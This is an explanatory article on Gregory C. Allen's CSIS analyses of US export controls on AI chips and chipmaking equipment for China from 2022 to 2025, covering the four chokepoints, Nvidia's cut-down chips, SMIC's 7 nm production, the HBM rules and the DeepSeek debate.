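# Gregory C. Allen's CSIS analyses of US chip export controls on China, 2022–2025

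## The October 2022 controls and Allen's first report

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before they sell certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In October 2022 the United States began using them to stop China from buying or making the most powerful AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models in data centres. Gregory C. Allen became one of the most cited interpreters of that policy. He had been director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center before he joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in April 2022 (CSIS 2022). He now runs his own research firm, Decision Tree Research, according to SEMICON Taiwan, a chip industry trade show. His first report on the controls, CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, appeared within days of the rules and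 explained them as a single system with four parts.

### How a chip comes to exist, and how US law reaches it

Nvidia and AMD, the American companies that lead the AI chip market, design their chips and leave the manufacturing to factories in Asia. A modern chip has tens of billions of transistors, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out the circuits and simulate them before manufacturing starts. Kleinhans (2022), in *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma*, counted more than 40 steps in the design process and found that only three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, had tools for all of them. All three are based in the United States, though Germany's Siemens now owns Mentor, and together they earn more than 75 percent of world EDA revenue.

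The factory, or fab, then prints the design onto silicon wafers. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung run the most advanced fabs that work for outside customers; SMIC is the leader in China. Each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, is named in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a more advanced process. In *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China*, published in TIME, Allen (2022) pointed out that some of the machines fabs depend on have a single supplier in the world, often an American one; he named Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The best-known supplier outside the US is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the newest lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light; the previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV). Kleinhans put ASML's own suppliers at 5,000, about 200 of them critical, including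 the German companies Zeiss for lenses and Trumpf for the laser. A chokepoint is a step in this chain that a few firms or countries dominate and can therefore deny to others.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. It can require a licence to export an item to anyone in a given country (a country-wide control). It can also require a licence for sales to a particular organisation by adding that organisation to its Entity List. Finally, it can impose an end-use control, which applies only if the seller knows that the goods will serve a forbidden purpose.

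The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends the US controls to factories abroad, including those in Taiwan. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Lawfare, 2022) explains that under the October 2022 version, an advanced chip made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it was made even partly with American production equipment. Every advanced fab in the world depends on American equipment, so in practice the rule covers all of them. A fab that defies it risks losing its supply of American machines.

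### The four chokepoints

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule with 139 pages of control-list entries and cross-references. Allen's contribution was to group them by the workaround each one blocks.

Allen began with the chips. BIS put high-performance processors, and computers containing them, on its control list and required a licence for any sale to China. Applications face a presumption of denial, meaning BIS refuses them unless there is a special reason to approve, so the requirement is effectively a ban. It applies equally to a Chinese army laboratory and an American company's data centre in Shanghai. It covers only chips above a performance threshold, and Nvidia soon designed chips that fell below it. A new foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends the ban to chips made in foreign factories, so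 Nvidia's foreign competitors cannot supply them instead. A second FDPR, paired with an end-use control, covers parts and equipment that the seller knows will go into a Chinese supercomputer.

China could respond by designing its own AI chips. Allen's second chokepoint is American design software, but the legal mechanism is less direct than his heading ("choking off its access to U.S.-made chip design software") suggests. When Kleinhans surveyed the restrictions that December, the only general one on design tools covered software for gate-all-around transistors, a structure that chipmakers need for features smaller than 3 nm. Twenty-eight Chinese organisations on the Entity List were also barred from buying the tools, but that ban predated October. In October, BIS used the FDPR to forbid any fab in the world from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers and, in Allen's reading, from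 making any chips for the 28 listed organisations. Even a designer with pirated software, or software it bought legally years ago, therefore has no foreign factory to make the chip. The United States had earlier used very similar restrictions to drive HiSilicon, the chip design arm of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, out of the market for several years.

That leaves manufacture at home. Allen sketched how it might go: Chinese engineers design the chip on pirated older software and a Chinese fab makes it with older technology, a path he saw as an extension of Huawei's own plans. The third chokepoint, manufacturing equipment, is meant to shut it. BIS put certain advanced machines on the control list for all of China. It also added an end-use control that covers any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knows that it will go to a Chinese fab that makes chips beyond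 certain limits. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists them:

- logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nm or below, if they use the non-planar transistors that came in at about that node;
- DRAM, the short-term memory of a computer, at 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash, the long-term memory, with 128 layers or more.

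Licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs face the presumption of denial, while BIS decides case by case on those for fabs owned by multinationals. American citizens and residents also need a licence to support such a fab, even when the equipment has no American content. *A Seismic Shift*, a CSIS analysis by other authors, reported that at least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip firms held US citizenship. Allen gave considerable weight to the restriction on American staff. Equipment makers keep engineers on site to repair and adjust their machines, and a fab that loses these engineers and its supply of spare parts may have to slow down or stop. Allen also noted that Washington had traditionally tried to stay two nodes ahead of China, whereas the new limits would push China below the level it had already reached, since SMIC was producing at 14 nm.

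The fourth and last chokepoint is the parts China needs to build its own chipmaking equipment. BIS required a licence for items on its control list that the seller knows will be used to develop or produce such equipment in China. Allen thought American superiority was more durable here than anywhere else in the chain, because Chinese toolmakers would have to repeat seven decades of work by the US industry. But this control is legally the weakest of the four, because it depends on what the seller knows and covers only parts under US jurisdiction, which may well exclude a German lens or laser.

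### The September criticism and Allen's reply

The first piece of the controls became public five weeks earlier. On September 1, 2022, Nvidia disclosed that new government restrictions on its best AI chips could cost it up to $400 million in sales, McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*. The government had sent AMD a similar letter. Many in the industry thought the restrictions would help Nvidia's Chinese competitors, Lee and Nellis (2022) reported for Reuters in *U.S. ban on Nvidia, AMD chips seen boosting Chinese rivals*. Biren, a Shanghai startup whose founders came from Nvidia and the Chinese internet company Alibaba, had just received independent test results that supported its claim to have beaten one of the banned chips. One analyst told Reuters that the ban had created a business opportunity for Biren. Others were more cautious, including Paul Triolo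 of the strategy firm Albright Stonebridge, who said the newcomers would also need a software ecosystem to compete with CUDA, the Nvidia platform on which most AI programmers work.

Allen set out the objection more rigorously than most of the people who made it. Chinese designers could not win customers because their chips were slower than Nvidia's, and they could not catch up because they had too few customers to benefit from scale. According to the objection, a ban on Nvidia would break this cycle by shifting the company's Chinese revenue to local designers, which would hurt China's data centres for a while but help its chip industry in the long run.

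Allen called the reasoning "sound" and agreed that a ban on chip sales would make no sense on its own. But this did not mean the policy defeated itself, because the September measures were only one of its four parts. With the other three in place, a Chinese designer could win all of Nvidia's former customers and still be unable to turn their money into chips. The controls bar TSMC from making the designer's best chips, Chinese fabs from buying the machines to make them, and Chinese toolmakers from buying the parts for those machines.

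How much a leak in one part of the controls weakens the whole depends a great deal on which part it is. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, found that China has kept finding ways to get restricted US-designed chips. This smuggling hurts the policy, but it does not revive the September objection, because each smuggled Nvidia chip takes a sale from a Chinese rival and keeps another customer on CUDA. Pirated design software also does limited harm, as long as the fabs refuse to make the chips designed with it.

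If the controls leak at the factory stage, however, the critics' argument applies in full. A Chinese designer that can place orders with a foreign fab through a front company has both customers and production. The same is true, at a higher cost, if a Chinese fab can manage with the equipment it has, and one already had. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, reports that SMIC produced and sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without EUV machines. SMIC used multi-patterning, in which a DUV machine exposes the same layer several times to draw finer lines than one pass allows. This raises the cost of each wafer and lowers the yield, the share of chips on it that work. The economics would be hopeless for TSMC, which has to compete for customers, but a Chinese AI company that can't buy from Nvidia or TSMC may pay for an expensive domestic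 chip because it has no alternative. As the critics had more or less said, the ban on chip sales creates the market that makes inefficient production worthwhile.

The four parts therefore work as a series of fallbacks, each meant to deal with what the previous one provokes, and the whole reply depends on the third. Allen knew of some of the weak points. He reported that China had been buying equipment far in excess of normal demand and that the consequences were "not yet clear". In his TIME article a month later, he went further, writing that American technology was irreplaceable in the near and medium term, but that the long-term result could be disastrous for the United States if allied countries came to supply alternatives. With those concessions, the reply becomes a claim about delay, and people who knew the industry disagreed about how long it would be. Tudor Brown, a former director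 of SMIC whom CSIS quoted in the second analysis, expected two to five years. Kleinhans thought it highly unlikely that China could replace ASML's EUV machines within the decade.

### Why Allen thought a military-only ban would fail

The controls cover all of China, though the US government's stated concern was largely with China's military. Allen attributes this breadth to military-civil fusion, China's strategy of tying its civilian technology sector to the military so that the military always has access to the best commercial technology. If that strategy works, a ban limited to military buyers will fail because sellers cannot tell which buyers are military. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the same point in the rule, writing that fusion "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses".

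His main example came from the Obama years. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship its Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators to Inspur, a Chinese computer maker, for certain supercomputers. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied and the department refused. In February 2015 BIS put the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which had built the Tianhe supercomputers, on the Entity List because it believed the machines were used for nuclear weapons work. According to Allen, the policy ended direct sales but did nothing to stop indirect ones. Shell companies bought the chips, and NUDT built world-leading machines with the latest banned Xeons.

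The university's best-known machine fits this account only in part. NUDT had planned to upgrade Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, with newer Intel accelerators. After the ban it installed a chip of its own, the Matrix-2000, as Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, reported. The replacement was more than twice as fast as the Intel part it displaced and nearly doubled the machine's peak performance. The main processors were still Xeons, but they were the original ones from 2013, and TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists the same old model in the finished system. (The upgrade did add 1,792 nodes with two Xeons each, so NUDT found more than 3,500 extra Intel chips somewhere, perhaps in old stock.)

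Jack Dongarra, who helps run that ranking, had drawn the opposite lesson from the episode. He told Lee and Nellis in September 2022 that the US embargo on Intel's chips had led China to design its own. He may have overstated the embargo's effect. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* inferred from the short timetable that NUDT must have been working on its accelerator for some time. Still, later events support Dongarra's reading more than Allen's, at least for supercomputers. In June 2026 a machine in Shenzhen with no American chips took first place in the ranking, according to The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*, though it came fourth on a benchmark that resembles AI work.

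Allen had better evidence available for the narrower point that bans on military buyers alone let chips through. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, a nuclear weapons laboratory, has been on the US blacklist since 1997 but was still using Intel Xeon Gold processors available on the open market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation. *Silicon Twist*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design. That is a small number, and it comes only from public records. But the military often bought finished systems from universities and private companies that no list of military buyers would cover, and CSET concluded that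 controls on particular end users were probably not enough. Allen seems to have been right on this point. His account of the Xeon ban omits that it also gave NUDT a reason to use its own chip, which is an earlier form of the September objection.

### What Allen described and what he endorsed

Allen's harshest phrase in the report was "strangling with an intent to kill", his description of the new American approach to much of China's technology sector. The government described its policy in milder terms. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the controls "targeted updates" to keep China from getting chips that it uses for advanced weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said his aim was to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services.

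Because BIS had cut off even older equipment for fabs already beyond the limits, Allen concluded that it wanted to put SMIC's 14 nm line out of business, along with the most advanced plants of the memory maker YMTC. The rule supports this reading, since BIS declared in it that Chinese ability to make such chips at home would be contrary to US interests. So does a speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, who wanted "as large of a lead as possible". In places, Allen inferred more than the text supports. He wrote that the measures were designed to put the 28 listed organisations, which he called chip design and supercomputing firms, out of business, but the list in the rule includes four universities and the face-recognition company SenseTime.

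Later in the report, Allen called the policy an "astutely targeted step forward" for American security and technology leadership. By "targeted" he meant that it hit a limited set of companies and a small share of chip demand, unlike that year's sanctions on Russia, which aimed at the whole economy. To critics who said that Washington was wasting its leverage too early, he answered that it was using some of its power to keep the rest. He approved of the policy but listed six gaps for the administration to close. A reader can accept his analysis of the four chokepoints without sharing that approval. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, funded the report. CSIS takes no policy positions of its own and attributes the conclusions solely to Allen.

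## The loopholes and the rule updates of October 2023 and December 2024

### How Nvidia kept selling to China

The ban on chip sales, the first of Allen's four chokepoints, had a loophole that Nvidia used within months. Large AI models run on hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so in 2022 BIS set thresholds for both a chip's calculation speed and its interconnect speed, which is how fast it communicates with other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds. Nvidia made versions of its A100 and H100 with slower interconnects but the same calculation speed, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800.

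Allen explained how this happened in a March 2025 CSIS paper, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Officials had expected the rule to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip for China, as is usual for AI chips. They did not realise that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Like most chipmakers, Nvidia builds in spare components and tiny electrical fuses so that it can switch off a defective part and still sell the chip. Industry sources confirmed to Allen that Nvidia turned A100s into A800s by blowing fuses to slow their interconnect. The H800 required some minor re-engineering.

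Former officials told Allen that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but BIS did not change the test until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the year to October 31, 2023 exceeded $9 billion, although that includes chips with little use in AI. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* estimated that shipments of the two cut-down chips were in the hundreds of thousands.

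In 2023 Allen reported that the slower interconnect imposed a penalty of 10 to 30 percent when training large models, which a subsidised Chinese company could absorb. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought the limits were meaningful but agreed that the loophole was real. He pointed out in *China Chips and Moore's Law* that TSMC made the H800 with EUV machines, which China could not buy.

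Allen's sources expected the penalty to grow as chips got faster if BIS left the cap on interconnect speed unchanged. Allen saw a problem with this too, because Huawei would have no reason to follow the American limit. At some point, a Huawei chip made with an older production process could outperform an Nvidia chip restricted by the cap. Chinese customers would then switch for ordinary commercial reasons, and Nvidia would eventually lose the market to its Chinese competitors.

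Arguably, the 2022 limits worked as intended, but slowly. Allen told The Wire China in late 2023 that they froze chip sales at roughly the state of the art of early 2020, which is why his title had referred to the *future* of AI. He said the later tightening may have come because the limits had never suited the goal, or because the release of ChatGPT had persuaded officials that they had less time than they thought. By 2025 he called the 2022 package flawed.

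### The A100 and the A800 under both tests

SemiAnalysis describes the 2022 processing score as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The interconnect limit was "600 Gbyte/s or more", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The A100's interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes per second, so the chip needed a licence. The A800 has the same score but didn't need a licence because its interconnect runs at 400 gigabytes per second.

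In October 2023 BIS dropped interconnect speed as a criterion. CSET explained that the replacement starts from nearly the same processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP). A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needs a licence. With that limit alone, a buyer could have avoided the controls by combining many weaker chips, but lowering the limit to 1,600 would also have caught gaming chips and obsolete data-centre chips. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more.

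The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. The A800 uses the same die, so blowing the fuses doesn't change its result under the new test.

| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnect speed (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 |
| Processing score / TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Performance density | 6.04 | 6.04 |
| Licence for China, October 2022 test | Yes | No |
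| Licence for China, October 2023 test | Yes | Yes |

BIS created what Allen called a "gray zone" below the banned range. The zone covers data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A company that wants to sell such a chip to China must notify BIS 25 days before shipping, and BIS can refuse.

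In *All In*, Rhodium Group interpreted the package as a warning to chip designers not to bother developing anything for China, because "the rules will catch up". Nvidia nevertheless announced the H20 before the end of the year. Allen told The Wire China that it was the best chip the grey zone allowed, so Washington could still block large orders. He seems to have been wrong that the H20 fell within the zone, because Nvidia's specifications give it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just outside both parts of the zone. Allen was right that it was inferior to the H800, but Nvidia at one point told investors it expected to sell more than a million H20s in China in 2024, for $12 billion.

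### The phone that SMIC was not supposed to be able to supply

On August 29, 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro smartphone. Its main processor was a 7 nm chip that Huawei's HiSilicon designed and SMIC manufactured. The chip mattered to Allen's argument because the third chokepoint, manufacturing equipment, was supposed to prevent SMIC from making it. Allen responded with CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023), which is much more pessimistic than his 2022 report.

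Allen did not think SMIC's 7 nm phone processor should have surprised anyone. TSMC had reached mass production at 7 nm by 2018 using only DUV machines, and SMIC had followed by 2022 with simple chips for cryptocurrency mining. A phone processor is harder to make because it contains dense blocks of memory, but SMIC mainly needed more practice with machines it already owned.

SMIC had been able to buy American equipment because an earlier rule was narrowly worded. When the first Trump administration put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it said it would refuse licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Hardly any equipment meets that description, because a machine that deposits or etches material for a 14 nm chip can usually do the same for a 7 nm chip. Allen's sources said fabs sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment between those generations.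 American toolmakers truthfully made this point in their licence applications, and the Commerce Department often approved them. Allen cites a Reuters count of 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. Some equipment needed no licence because American companies had built it in Singapore or Malaysia. The listing definitely blocked almost nothing except EUV machines, which a Dutch company sells.

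The October 2022 rule replaced that test with the end-use control, which depends on what the seller knows. If SMIC orders an etching machine and signs a statement that it will use it for 28 nm chips, the sale is legal as long as the seller has no evidence that the statement is false. The machine works equally well at 7 nm, and officials in Washington would find it very hard to check how SMIC uses it. SMIC can also order through a shell company, and industry sources told Allen that it had a network of them. The problem is worse for spare parts, because a distributor can send them anywhere.

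It is unclear how much of this happened. One source called the diversion of parts and materials "rampant", while others told Allen that the rumours about complete machines were entirely false. He asked for an investigation and did not claim to have proof. SMIC also had less need to lie than this suggests, because it had bought heavily before the rule, and Japan's own restrictions began only in late July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from those two countries.

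Chinese state media declared that the phone proved the sanctions had failed. Allen answered that controls can miss some of their aims and still have strategic value. He acknowledged that the controls were supposed to end even SMIC's 14 nm production, and that SMIC had advanced instead. But his sources put SMIC's yield at about 50 percent, compared with the 76 percent TSMC had reached at 7 nm in 2017. SMIC also had no economical way past 7 nm without EUV.

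The distinction is sound, but it does not settle whether the policy was worthwhile. Allen himself concluded in the same report that the United States had incurred "essentially all of the costs" of an aggressive policy without getting all the benefits. His evidence for the benefits is also weaker than it looks. In December 2024, he wrote that SMIC had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month but was stuck in the low tens of thousands. In 2023, however, he had put the planned 7 nm capacity of SMIC's most advanced fab at 35,000 wafers a month. SMIC's shortfall is far smaller when measured against that plan.

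BIS tightened the equipment rules along with the chip test in October 2023. Allen told The Wire China that the important change was a new standard for American content, which in effect blocked Dutch sales of immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC uses for its advanced chips. He expected this to make it harder for SMIC to double its output or multiply it by ten, but he did not expect it to close the company's existing 7 nm plant. Emily Benson noted in CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* that the American limits on some DUV machines now went further than the Dutch government's. BIS also added 13 organisations to the Entity List, including Biren, a startup that some in the industry had expected to profit from the ban on Nvidia. Foreign fabs now needed a licence to supply Biren.

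### Memory, machines and two exceptions

The next major package came on December 2, 2024, and Allen analyzed it in detail in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The main new measure was a ban on selling China high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that supplies an AI processor with data. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting. BIS had already banned the sale of AI processors to China but had still allowed sales of HBM. Three companies dominate the world HBM market, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and Huawei was buying mostly from Samsung.

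BIS defined the new limit by memory bandwidth density, which is the gigabytes a memory stack can transfer per second divided by its area in square millimetres. According to Allen, the country-wide ban applies above 3.3, so a stack of 100 square millimetres would be banned if it could transfer more than 330 gigabytes per second. In practice, China may still buy nothing newer than HBM2, which dates from 2016, and only under strict conditions that exclude its use in AI chips.

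The ban does not apply to memory already permanently attached to a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 with its newer HBM3, while Huawei could no longer legally buy HBM3 for its own chips. Allen concluded that the rule helped Nvidia by hurting its Chinese competitors. The rule partly answers the objection of September 2022, because BIS restricted an input that Chinese designers need and still let a weakened Nvidia chip compete with theirs.

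BIS greatly extended the foreign direct product rule for equipment. A machine can now fall under American jurisdiction if it contains even one chip made with American equipment, and nearly every machine does. Allen observed that this would cover even a tool that a Chinese company built entirely with Chinese chips, since Chinese fabs use American equipment too. Nobody expected to enforce the rule against such a tool. The targets were American toolmakers with factories in places like Malaysia, and foreign companies that can't risk a fight with Washington.

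BIS exempted exports from countries that apply equivalent controls. ASML can ship from the Netherlands under Dutch rules and Tokyo Electron from Japan under Japanese ones, but if either sells from a plant elsewhere, the American rule applies. This limit gives both companies less reason to move production abroad, as ASML had threatened to do earlier that year. South Korea was not exempt. Officials told Allen they hoped the omission would persuade Seoul to adopt similar controls, though he suspected Seoul might prefer to stay under the American rule so that it could blame Washington and avoid Chinese retaliation.

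Allen's sharpest criticism was about two Chinese memory makers. BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List but left off CXMT, the strongest Chinese producer of DRAM, the type of memory used to build HBM. According to a trade press report he quoted, CXMT had grown from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. Lack of EUV is also less of a handicap in memory, where even Micron did not plan to use it until 2025. Allen thought the reason was "quite simple": CXMT was too good a customer for the world's toolmakers. That is plausible, but he offered little direct evidence beyond an unconfirmed report that Japan had lobbied against the listing.

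The other company, XMC, is a subsidiary of the flash memory maker YMTC and, according to Allen, Huawei's main partner for producing HBM. BIS did put XMC on the list, citing a significant risk that it would make advanced chips. But in the same package it created an exception for a "Restricted Fabrication Facility" and made XMC eligible, so suppliers can still ship it a range of equipment without a licence, provided they do not know of any advanced use. Allen conceded that this was stricter than before, when XMC was not on the list at all, but he objected that it relied once more on the end-use control. The eight new warning signs that BIS had just written for exporters to check suggest that it also had doubts about that control.

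### The complaint about delay

Allen's main complaint about the rules is that China could see each one coming. The timeline is clearest for HBM. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that Washington was likely to restrict it, Chinese companies were stockpiling on a massive scale by early August, and the rule appeared in December. CXMT had reportedly started buying HBM production equipment in February, when American commentators had only suggested that HBM was the logical next target. The same thing had happened with chips. Tencent said in 2023 that it had enough A800s and H800s for several years.

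A stockpile of foreign machines also gives a chipmaker time to learn how to replace them. Dylan Patel of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis gave an example in *Trump's Export Control Strategy*, a conversation with Allen and the podcast host Jordan Schneider. YMTC expected a ban on certain etching machines, so it bought large numbers of them from Lam Research, along with years of spare parts. It then ran Chinese machines next to them and compared the data. By late 2024, Patel said, YMTC was close to having a domestic replacement.

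Allen had told The Wire China a year earlier that selling China almost everything and selling it almost nothing were both coherent policies. The "worst of all possible worlds", he said, was to announce that you intend to hold China back and then sell it the means to escape. In December 2024, Stratechery summarized his view as "needs to accept it already declared silicon war", referring to the United States. Allen recommended simple country-wide bans, issued quickly and corrected often. He told Schneider that "faster and good enough" almost always beats slower and theoretically perfect.

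When companies complained that the 2022 rule had given them too little time to prepare, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and hoard parts for supercomputers. The agency had skipped the usual round of public comment to act quickly, but the resulting rule contained the A800 loophole. BIS had consulted its technical advisory committees before publishing, but evidently not well enough to learn what Nvidia could do with a finished chip. Longer consultation might have revealed this, although Nvidia had no commercial reason to volunteer it. Companies also told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and that small firms would either break it unknowingly or give up legitimate sales.

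The stronger argument for going slowly is that the controls need allied consent. Raimondo said in December 2024 that she had to be "damn sure" China couldn't simply buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe. Allen made the Commerce Department's case in the Wire China interview, saying there is not much point in blocking an American machine if a foreign competitor will supply one. Sources in his 2023 report described Japanese and Korean suppliers "gorging themselves" on the business that American companies had lost. Diplomacy also makes secrecy difficult. Benson reported that Washington had even briefed Chinese officials on the October 2023 rules. She took the plan for yearly updates as a sign that the government could adapt, while Allen saw a schedule that China could easily beat.

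This argument applies far more to equipment than to chips. Nvidia made about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022, according to one estimate Allen cites, and the foreign direct product rule already covered TSMC and every other advanced fab. BIS therefore did not need Dutch or Japanese permission to stop sales of the A800. It used part of the time to review 43 public comments and revise the chip limits with its technical committees, and the resulting test was clearly better. But the A800 and H800 remained legal to sell in China for about ten months after officials understood the problem.

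## DeepSeek, Huawei and the AI diffusion rule

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia had lost about $600 billion in market value in a single day. Chinese state media and many American commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. Allen responded with the March 2025 CSIS report on DeepSeek and Huawei, and on April 8 he repeated much of it in *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, his testimony to a House subcommittee.

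Allen conceded that DeepSeek's success partly reflected flaws in the 2022 rule. But he thought the controls could still protect an American lead if Washington stopped large-scale smuggling of AI chips and kept Huawei and SMIC from offering a workable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. He expected both to be "exceedingly difficult" and thought controls could at best slow China down.

### The $5.6 million training run

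The $5.576 million training cost that shook investors came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model from which it built R1. Training took 2,788,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, priced at an estimated $2 an hour (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). The figure covers only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of earlier experiments or the cost of running the model for users. Allen noted that DeepSeek had been open about this, and he told the House that it was unfair to compare the figure with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies need. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

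Some commentators suspected that the results were Chinese propaganda. Allen called this "simply false", because researchers at American universities had already reproduced some of the results. American companies had discovered several of DeepSeek's techniques earlier and kept them secret, but other techniques were new. For example, DeepSeek's engineers wrote parts of their software in PTX, a lower-level language than Nvidia's CUDA, which gave them finer control over how each chip divided its work. Allen judged the resulting models equal to the best American models of mid-2024.

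He also found the evidence of distillation (training a model on another model's answers) "quite strong". DeepSeek's early models often identified themselves as ChatGPT when users asked what they were. If DeepSeek learned from ChatGPT's output, its low costs also leave out work OpenAI paid for.

Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. Ben Thompson of Stratechery had noticed that many of DeepSeek's techniques reduce communication between chips, which is where the H800 is weak. Allen took this as strong evidence that DeepSeek had used H800s as it claimed, though perhaps not only H800s. High-Flyer had also bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any controls applied, and only four other Chinese companies owned that many. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) similarly concluded that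 DeepSeek still needed very sophisticated chips and had taken advantage of gaps and lags in the controls.

### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, drew a different lesson, arguing that China's efficiency gains were a direct response to the restrictions and that by limiting access to chips the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also thought DeepSeek's efficiency was probably an indirect effect of the controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* went further, suggesting that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress in AI.

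Allen accepted that Chinese labs looked for savings that suited the H800, because that was the most attractive research open to them. But every leading lab, American or Chinese, was already trying to get more from its chips and had a large financial reason to do so. He cited an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms were improving AI performance about threefold a year, and DeepSeek's results fit that trend. High-Flyer, a trading firm that competed on speed, had been obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed.

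This refutes the idea that Chinese labs cared about efficiency only because of the controls, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that the controls changed what they discovered. The evidence that persuaded Allen that DeepSeek used H800s is also evidence that the H800's weakness steered its research. That may not have helped China overall. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which first appeared in The Wire China, pointed out that a lab short of computing power can't run as many experiments, and that if scarcity really produced better research, startups with few chips would lead the field. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American labs could apply them on much larger computers, and Allen said they were already doing so.

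Allen's second objection was that Zhang did not compare China's progress with what it would have achieved if its companies had been free to buy chips. He pointed out that before the controls Chinese firms were already producing more AI patents than American firms and nearly as many highly cited papers, and were spending almost as much on data centres. He thought it "entirely possible" that without the controls China would already be ahead. In his December 2025 Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he considered it possible and "perhaps even likely" that without them the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been built in China.

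It is the right question, but nobody can observe the answer, and patents are a poor guide to who would have built the best models. Statements by Chinese executives are better evidence. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that the shortage of chips and computing power was the most severe difficulty. Both men had an interest in getting more chips, but they were unlikely to complain about a policy that was helping them.

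Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, which Allen took to be the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s. Allen had reported a penalty of only 10 to 30 percent in 2023, so Liang's figure probably includes other handicaps. Liang's comments show that the bans hurt DeepSeek, but not how much further it would have got without the bans.

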